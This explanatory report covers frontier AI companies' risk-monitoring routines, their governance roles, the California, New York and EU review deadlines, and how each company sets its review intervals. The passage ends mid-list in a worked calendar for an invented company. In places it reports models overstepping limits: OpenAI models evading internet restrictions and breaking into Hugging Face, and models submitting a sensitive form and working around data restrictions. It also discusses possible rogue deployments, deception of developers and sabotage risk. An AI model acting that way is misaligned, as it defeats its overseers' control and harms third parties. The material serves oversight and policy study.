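# How frontier AI companies monitor catastrophic risk: review cycles, indicators and management oversight

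## What a risk-monitoring routine is and who takes part

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, plan for the possibility that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the work of the people who run it. A risk-monitoring routine is a set of repeated checks a company uses to try to notice such a danger early enough to act. Staff test what the models can do and whether the protections around them work, watch how the models behave, and report to people with the authority to delay or restrict a model.

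Companies usually set out the routine in a safety framework, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with such frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California, New York and the European Union have since added legal duties.

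### What the routine measures

Companies define capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to give significant help with a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon to people who have only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI has a similar threshold but, in the wording that METR reproduces, counts only help beyond what a novice could have got from the tools of 2021.

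It is hard to determine whether a model has crossed such a line. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

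Propensity is what a model tends to do, and it can differ greatly from capability. A model may know enough virology to be dangerous and still refuse nearly every request to use that knowledge. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic measured how much one of these versions helped people with virology protocols. Testing such a version prevents refusals from hiding the model's ability, but an employee could also misuse it. Propensity matters more once a model works alone over many steps, because it might then deceive its overseers or interfere with their work without anyone asking it to.

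A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. For biological weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and the company must decide whether to accept it.

A safeguard that a company has adopted can fail to run. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the company's report that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched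 off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The harm was probably slight, but for eleven months the residual risk was higher than Anthropic believed. This didn't require any model to become more capable, and the classifiers may have worked well everywhere else. In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic published an assessment of its overall risk that didn't consider those platforms. It has since changed its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

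### Why one review is not enough

Testing each model only once, shortly before release, would miss a good deal of the risk, because that risk arises earlier or later.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins weeks or months before the public hears of the model. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. During this period, models may have access to training systems, safety tests and the company's own code, and few outsiders can examine the models.

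Other models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that appeared more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic did not intend to release. The Next Web reported that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a deployment. If only a release triggers a review, a company can keep using a model like this indefinitely without reviewing it.

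Models also change, as does the work they do. Developers keep training a model after staff start using it, connect it to new tools, and give it more responsibility. According to Anthropic, language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023, but now they browse the web, run code and operate computers. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's production systems. A reassuring test of a model in a chat window is therefore weak evidence about the risk the same model poses when it can run commands on a server.

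During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to argue that pre-release tests through an external interface, the kind most outside evaluators have been able to run, miss risks that depend on how a developer uses its models internally.

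Conclusions about risk go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected their ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

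These are the reasons to review the whole company regularly as well as reviewing each model for release. METR calls its own exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific", which describes the difference.

| | Release review | Recurring review |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it due | A new model approaches release | A date on the calendar |
| What it covers | One model or a closely related group | All released models, and internal models that add significant risk |
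| What it has to settle | Whether this model can go out, and with which safeguards | How much risk the company poses now, and whether the benefits justify it |
| What Anthropic publishes | A system card, with each release | A Risk Report, every three to six months |
| Where it is weak | Models with no planned release, and changes after release | Changes between one date and the next |

A system card describes a new model's abilities, behavior and test results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that Risk Reports include some of the same material, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards, but also assess the overall level of risk. Under Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report describes the company as of a stated date no more than 30 days before publication; the one published on August 14, 2026 uses July 15. Anthropic's August *Risk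 Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use, which are relevant even without a product launch.

A recurring review does not guarantee full coverage. Anthropic's first was company-wide, yet it omitted the contractor platforms, where 50,000 people were talking to its models.

### The monitoring loop

Both kinds of review run through the same five steps: measure, compare with a limit, decide, record, check.

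In the biological example, the numerical measurements are of two kinds. Risk indicators, such as a score on a test of weapons-related biology, show whether danger is rising. Safeguard indicators show whether a protection is working, and might include the share of all traffic that passes through the classifier. Much of the evidence is not numerical, such as a specialist's opinion of how useful the model's advice would be to a beginner.

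Staff then compare the results with a limit the company set in advance. This may be the capability threshold itself or an alert threshold, which is set lower to give people time to act before the model reaches the dangerous level. The comparison leaves room for judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

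Deciding means choosing whether to release the model, hold it back, restrict who can use it, strengthen a safeguard, or get better evidence first. Carrying on as before is also a decision, and it needs reasons as much as the others do.

The record should hold the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that general risk management standards already require organizations to record assessment results, communicate them and review them at the appropriate level. Without a record, nobody can later tell whether a bad outcome came from bad luck, missing evidence or an overruled warning.

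The last step is to check that people did what the record describes and that the safeguards work as described. This step was most needed on the contractor platforms. Anthropic had classifiers and a written account of them, but the classifiers were off on those platforms. The same setting had turned off logging, so the absence of alarms was not evidence that the safeguards were working. The findings from a check then inform the next round of measurement. In this case, Anthropic inferred that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web.

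### Who takes part

Technical teams run the tests, operate the safeguards and write the first account of the risk. They know the evidence best, but they may also have built what they are assessing.

An internal safety committee, usually made up of senior specialists, challenges that account before it reaches the decision-makers. At OpenAI, for example, this committee reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm.

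Executives decide how to respond to a risk assessment and control the money and staff needed to carry out that decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate and how the company responds to it.

The board of directors oversees the executives. It needs to know whether they are keeping to the company's limits, and it should hear any serious concern they have not dealt with. Passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it is called escalation. Without a clear path for escalation, a routine depends on the goodwill of whoever hears the bad news first. Internal auditors can help the directors find out whether staff follow the routine. Under the scheme in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), they would report directly to the board.

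Outside reviewers and regulators test the company's conclusions without sharing its stake in the answer. Regulators also have legal powers that reviewers lack. The usual difficulty for reviewers is getting access. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exercise found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. They want evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access like an employee's.

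### How far the public record reaches

Anyone can read the frameworks, the system cards and the public versions of the Risk Reports. Companies also publish accounts of particular incidents. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Court testimony sometimes describes how executives and directors behaved. The minutes of safety committees and boards mostly stay private, and so do the internal dashboards that staff would use to track indicators.

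These documents are not equally good evidence. A framework establishes what a company has promised. A Risk Report is the company's own account of what it did, and it can be candid and still wrong, as February's was. A company's silence is even harder to interpret. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. The rivals may have fewer failures, may not have looked for them, or may prefer not to disclose them.

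Outsiders occasionally learn about a company's internal disagreements. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code. The published review showed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the rating for risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It also showed that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that the model's review ranked among the most informative about alignment.

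Outside reviews narrow the gap, but the companies largely set the terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the four-company exercise in early 2026, METR let participants withdraw silently before they approved the use of their private information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its working relationships. It could not solidly defend these claims, and they mattered little to its main findings.

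A company's assurance remains unverified when even a reviewer has not seen the underlying data. Anthropic told US congressman Greg Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behavior in three incidents. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

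## Review dates set by law

A company that offers a frontier model in both the United States and Europe must meet recurring risk-review deadlines set by California, New York and the European Union. These are minimums, and companies may add voluntary reviews. Most of the deadlines are for reporting an assessment or reconsidering a policy, while companies largely decide how often to test their models.

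### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

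- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, fifty separate thefts of $30 million each would not qualify, even though they would total $1.5 billion. The definition also excludes information already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in the value of a company's shares.

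Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's approval. The deadline applies to the summary, so a company that made no assessments in a given quarter would arguably have nothing to send. But the company must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, which makes it harder to skip assessments. How often they happen therefore depends mostly on the company's own framework. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't see how much they contain.

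The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

Large developers must give employees who work on safety incidents an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the act. The company must send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

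Incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Few incidents qualify, because three of the four categories require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

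That leaves room for argument about a model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024.

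Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Employees who work on safety incidents can themselves sue if a developer breaks the act's whistleblower protections, for example by retaliating against them. The state is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

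### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law to address Hochul's concern that the original was not specific enough. The two laws have the same definition of catastrophic risk, size thresholds, yearly framework review and 30-day rule.

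A company that already follows California's SB 53 must still make several changes to comply with New York's law. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), summaries of internal-use assessments are due every three months, as under SB 53, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A company that spends ten days confirming a strong suspicion could therefore miss this deadline while still meeting California's.

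A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contacts, before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes. A missing or false statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of a more serious kind, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones.

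New York's new office can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, so the state may add more dates to the calendar. Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the only one in the United States to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

### The EU Code of Practice

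The EU's AI Act is the binding law in Europe, and companies can comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, than any US state law. A model can therefore fall below California's threshold and still be subject to the European rules.

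For each such model, a company that signs the Code prepares a Model Report, which explains the risks, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that this justification no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives as examples further training that changes a model's abilities, riskier uses inside the company's systems, and a serious incident.

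There is also a scheduled check. As OpenAI applies the Code, it decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's own test, which compares it with another model.

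The six-month check can miss older models. Once a company releases a more capable model, the earlier one may no longer be among its most capable, even if millions of people still use it. Any update then depends on someone noticing that the original justification no longer holds.

The Code also requires companies to assess, at least every 12 months, whether their safety framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. OpenAI promises that if it finds it has not met the Code's requirements, it will make a plan to fix the failure.

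The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk, and suits a board committee. Ownership means managing the risks directly, and usually falls to executives or heads of research and product teams. Support means helping those owners and monitoring their work, for example under a chief risk officer. Assurance means checking independently that the arrangements are adequate and reporting to the board, as an internal audit team might.

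The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a far stronger incentive than California's $1 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

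### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could override state AI laws, but it had not done so by December 2026. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order by President Donald Trump created a task force to challenge these laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws.

The most concrete proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. For three years after enactment, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the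 draft, and that California lawmakers had proposed further rules, including independent oversight of frontier developers.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could quickly remove the state dates, though it would not affect the European ones. Until then, companies must meet both.

### OpenAI's single framework for California and Europe

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as the safety framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the separate framework it keeps under the EU Code. METR had already sketched such a combination for an imaginary company in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

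OpenAI's document restates several legal duties almost unchanged. The company will assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates SB 53 and the Code took effect. It will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Before publication, the changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish board holds the oversight role for EU purposes, but the document does not name who holds the ownership, support or assurance roles.

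OpenAI's framework also gives no schedule for the summaries the company sends California about risks from internal use of its models. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the schedule, but without it the public can't tell whether the company reports every three months or less often. OpenAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines", but the framework doesn't list them.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who track OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general, calls the document a "narrower, weaker version" of the company's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, citing four differences.

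| Subject | Preparedness Framework, as Not For Private Gain describes it | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest ("critical") danger level | OpenAI stops further development | OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk; no explicit promise to stop development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
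| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Determines threat models, threshold crossings and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations that inform the decision to accept a risk |
| Models in internal use | Apply the framework | Apply it "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Both sides agree that the legal document covers less, but Not For Private Gain thinks the omissions cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the practices left out. Its own report contains some evidence against this: OpenAI paused part of its training and testing when a model called Astra approached the critical level for hacking, as the voluntary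 Preparedness Framework would suggest.

The difference still matters for enforcement. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, and OpenAI has chosen the newer document as that framework. If OpenAI kept developing a model at the critical level, it could break the Preparedness Framework without incurring that penalty. The attorney general might still have a case if OpenAI had made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also prohibits. The law gives every company a reason to separate its documents this way, because a company can be fined for breaking any promise it adds to the legal one.

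The gap on internal use looks like the most serious of the four. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's scope statement mentions only that example. It is unclear whether the document also covers other risks, such as an employee using an internal model to help make a weapon.

### One year of legal dates

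This calendar is for a company that is subject to all three sets of rules, keeps the default three-month schedule, and starts its recurring deadlines on January 1, 2027. In practice, each company would count its deadlines from its own last report or review.

| When in 2027 | What is due | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Disclosure statement on file in New York | RAISE Act |
| End of March, June, September and December | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the California and New York offices | SB 53, RAISE Act |
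| End of March, June, September and December | Employees' safety reports, and the company's responses, to officers and directors | SB 53 |
| End of June and December | Decision on updating Model Reports for the most capable models | EU Code |
| By the end of December | Review of the safety framework, including whether the company followed it | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU Code |
| On or before each release of a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | SB 53, RAISE Act |
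| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | New version and justification | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | Report to an appropriate authority | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | Report to the New York office | RAISE Act |
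| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report to the California office | SB 53 |
| When the reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold | Updated Model Report | EU Code |

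## Setting the review calendar

The law largely leaves the timing of tests to companies, so each company needs its own review triggers, which are dates, events or measured changes that make a review due. METR found that safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. This gives the rough order of the reviews but not the time between them.

### Dates, events and growth

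A review set for a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. Fixed dates are therefore the best trigger for catching unnoticed failures, such as classifiers that have stopped running, because these wouldn't trigger a review tied to a release or a change in what the model can do. Fixed dates also let staff book outside experts and laboratory time months ahead. However, models don't improve on a schedule. A company that reviews itself every June and December, and gets a much stronger model in July, could use it for five months while relying on conclusions about weaker ones.

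The event that triggers a review can be a release, the start of a training run, the first use of a model by staff, or a decision to connect it to new tools. The evidence is then fresh and can influence a decision, but that decision often comes with a deadline. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in 2026, two employees warned executives that security was too weak. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* relays an earlier report, published in the Financial Times in 2025, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still "really rigorous"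 and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

Event-triggered reviews also depend on which events the company counts. Anthropic was never going to release Model 2, so a release could not have triggered a review of the model.

A growth trigger makes a review due once models have improved by a set amount, so faster progress brings more frequent reviews. One measure of improvement is effective compute, which multiplies the increase in computing power used for training by the gain in efficiency from better methods. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold rise. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it quadruples in 12 × ln 4 / ln g months. At ninefold growth, a rule requiring a review at every fourfold rise would produce one about every seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, to an 81-fold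 rise in a year, reviews would come about every four months without any change to the policy.

Effective compute is only a proxy for danger, though. Two models with the same effective compute can differ greatly in their virology skills, and new tools can make a model riskier without further training. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has proposed a common industry measure that would combine perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has not set the exact threshold. Neither effective compute nor perplexity would show that a classifier is switched off.

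A company therefore needs triggers of every kind, and a rule that whichever comes first makes the review due.

### How Anthropic changed its intervals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic reported finishing its latest evaluations three days late. Staff used the extra days to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Some of the evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a model can look weaker than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model was low.

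The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training run. Anthropic explained that the earlier three-month cycle had led its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and developing better methods.

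The argument is sensible, but the only public evidence for it is a three-day delay and the company's own account of how its teams spent their time. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a lighter schedule. The same revision dropped a margin that made long gaps safer. The first policy had called for a sixfold buffer between the models that staff tested and the dangerous level, which would have covered a fourfold rise. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and said that the science was not mature enough to make such predictions confidently. The 2024 policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results. A rough estimate may be better than a precise number that nobody can justify, but it makes it harder to tell how long the company can safely wait between reviews.

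Anthropic later added a trigger based on capability growth. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It did so because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgment had become more subjective than it liked. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

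Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and introduced the Risk Report, which is due for publication every three to six months. The 2024 interval had applied to testing. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, so any calendar based on it should note the version used. The details here come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

That version introduced the gap of up to 30 days between a report's coverage date and its publication. Anthropic said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which is easier if staff don't have to make last-minute changes. A report covers every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an internally used model only if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated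 research than models in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

The 30 days lengthen the maximum delay before a change appears in a Risk Report. The August 2026 report need not cover anything after July 15, and the next report isn't due until mid-February 2027, so a change on July 16 might not appear for almost seven months.

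Off-cycle analyses are meant to shorten the wait. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks in two circumstances:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all the models for which it has publicly analyzed risks related to chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models for which it has publicly analyzed such risks.

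The earlier public analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another document.

For an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, so a slow one delays the analysis. Both conditions concern stronger or riskier models, so neither applies when a safeguard fails on an existing model, as happened on the contractor platforms. Anthropic says it will generally report such departures from its described practice in the next Risk Report. A company that copies these rules should add a third condition for safeguards that turn out not to work.

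If Anthropic put a covered model into internal use between Risk Reports, it must also explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This review is useful, but it cannot prevent harm that occurs before the next report.

### Google's checks after post-training

Google times its reviews mainly by events. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google gives a new frontier model a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external deployment, to examine how close the model is to Google's capability thresholds. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold.

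Repeating the full assessment for every later version would be expensive, so Google first checks whether it needs to:

1. When a post-training run ends, staff make a "material capability change assessment" of various checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. They consider each version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and compare it with the last version that had a full assessment.
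2. If they find meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, they ask whether the change could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. To help answer this, they may run lighter, partly automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests.
3. If it could, the new version needs another full assessment before it goes to outside users.

In the first step, Google measures changes from the last full assessment. If staff compared each version only with the one just before it, a model could improve a great deal through a series of small updates, none of them large enough to count.

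The check could still miss a narrow improvement. Post-training that makes a model much better at one part of virology might barely affect its general benchmark scores, and the lighter tests that could reveal the change are optional. Companies that use this method would benefit from running at least a few dangerous-capability tests every time.

The larger gap concerns models used only inside the company. Google says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and it can run its early warning tests more often if progress is fast. It also requires adequate safeguards for "high-risk internal deployment" of models that reach its capability levels for automated research. But only external deployment clearly triggers a full assessment, and the process has no fixed dates. A model that is never deployed externally could therefore go without a full assessment unless someone decides it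 needs one.

### OpenAI's reviews during training

OpenAI uses both automated tests and slower studies by human experts. Staff can repeat the automated tests after every significant training run, but an expert study may take so long that they have to start it well before they know the release date.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards in place as soon as a model under development reaches the critical level, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The company therefore has to test models during development, because a test just before release would be too late to meet this requirement.

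Astra's hacking ability is a recent example. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the critical level. That possibility was enough to justify a precaution, so the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and concluded on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold.

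During the same period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, and often lets the model run code and use other tools. The company also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. It said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

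OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes a review procedure for frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI believes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in more detail and writes that it also applies to starting a run.

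The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run.

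After approval, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. The approval therefore depends on the facts that supported it remaining true, which is not usually the case with a release review.

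The guidelines are early, and OpenAI said it was putting them into practice and expected to revise them. It hopes the documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop complex new properties at each level of capability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models earlier the same day, so the company released the guidelines while dealing with the problem they address.

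A company that adopts these requirements has to decide what counts as "continuing" a run, since a run can go on nonstop for months. It could require fresh documents at fixed checkpoints, after a set rise in test scores, or whenever the model gets a new tool.

### A worked calendar for one company

Suppose that an invented company, Larch, releases two models in 2027, Larch 1 and Larch 2. It also builds a stronger model, Larch R, which helps its researchers and never goes on sale. Larch borrows from all three companies and adopts these rules:

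- **Dates:** Larch reviews the whole company in June and December. At the end of March and September it makes a shorter check that every safeguard is running everywhere it should. The four dates match the quarterly summaries for California and New York.
- **Events:** A new model gets a full assessment before staff start using it, and Larch updates the assessment before any release. A large training run needs safety documents first. An internal model gets a review before it receives significant new powers.
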